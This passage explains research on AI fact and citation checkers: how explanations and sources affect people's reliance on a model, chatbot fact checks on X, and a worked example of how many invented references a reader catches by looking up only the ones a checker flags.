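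In a 2025 experiment with about 300 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a model. Sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. A checker that links to the court record or paper it found therefore gives readers a better chance of noticing its mistakes than one that only explains its verdict.

Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found the most favourable result in a 2025 study of fact checks by Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that X users can ask about posts. In a survey experiment with about 1,600 Americans, the fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks do in other studies. Reactions to Grok differed by party when people knew which chatbot they were reading. The result may be more favourable than DeVerna's because the models were better, but the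 claims and the form of the fact checks also differed.

None of these experiments used citations, which a reader can often check with one search. Language models do not always use a checker's verdict well either. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the output of bibtex-updater, the model caught only 48% of the references with swapped authors, although the program alone had caught 98.5%. The model often dismissed correct warnings as database quirks.

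### Whether a checker makes people check less

In a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found that people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it for a task, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. These are self-reports, and they do not show that confidence in AI caused people to think less. People may also reasonably check less when a tool is reliable.

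Whether looking up only the flagged references does harm depends on what the reader would have done without the checker. Suppose a careful reader recognises 95% of the invented references they look up. Looking up all 1,000 references in the earlier example would catch 19 of the 20 invented ones, while looking up only the 66 that the checker flags would catch 16. A reader who relies on the checker therefore misses 4, compared with 1 if they would otherwise have looked up everything and 20 if they would have looked up nothing.

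The checker here catches 85% of invented references, so a reader who looks up only the flagged references will find more of the invented ones than by looking up fewer than 85% of all references at random. Checking only the flagged ones is also far less work, unless the reader would have checked very few. A lawyer with fifteen cases in a brief can look up all fifteen and should not let a checker replace that.
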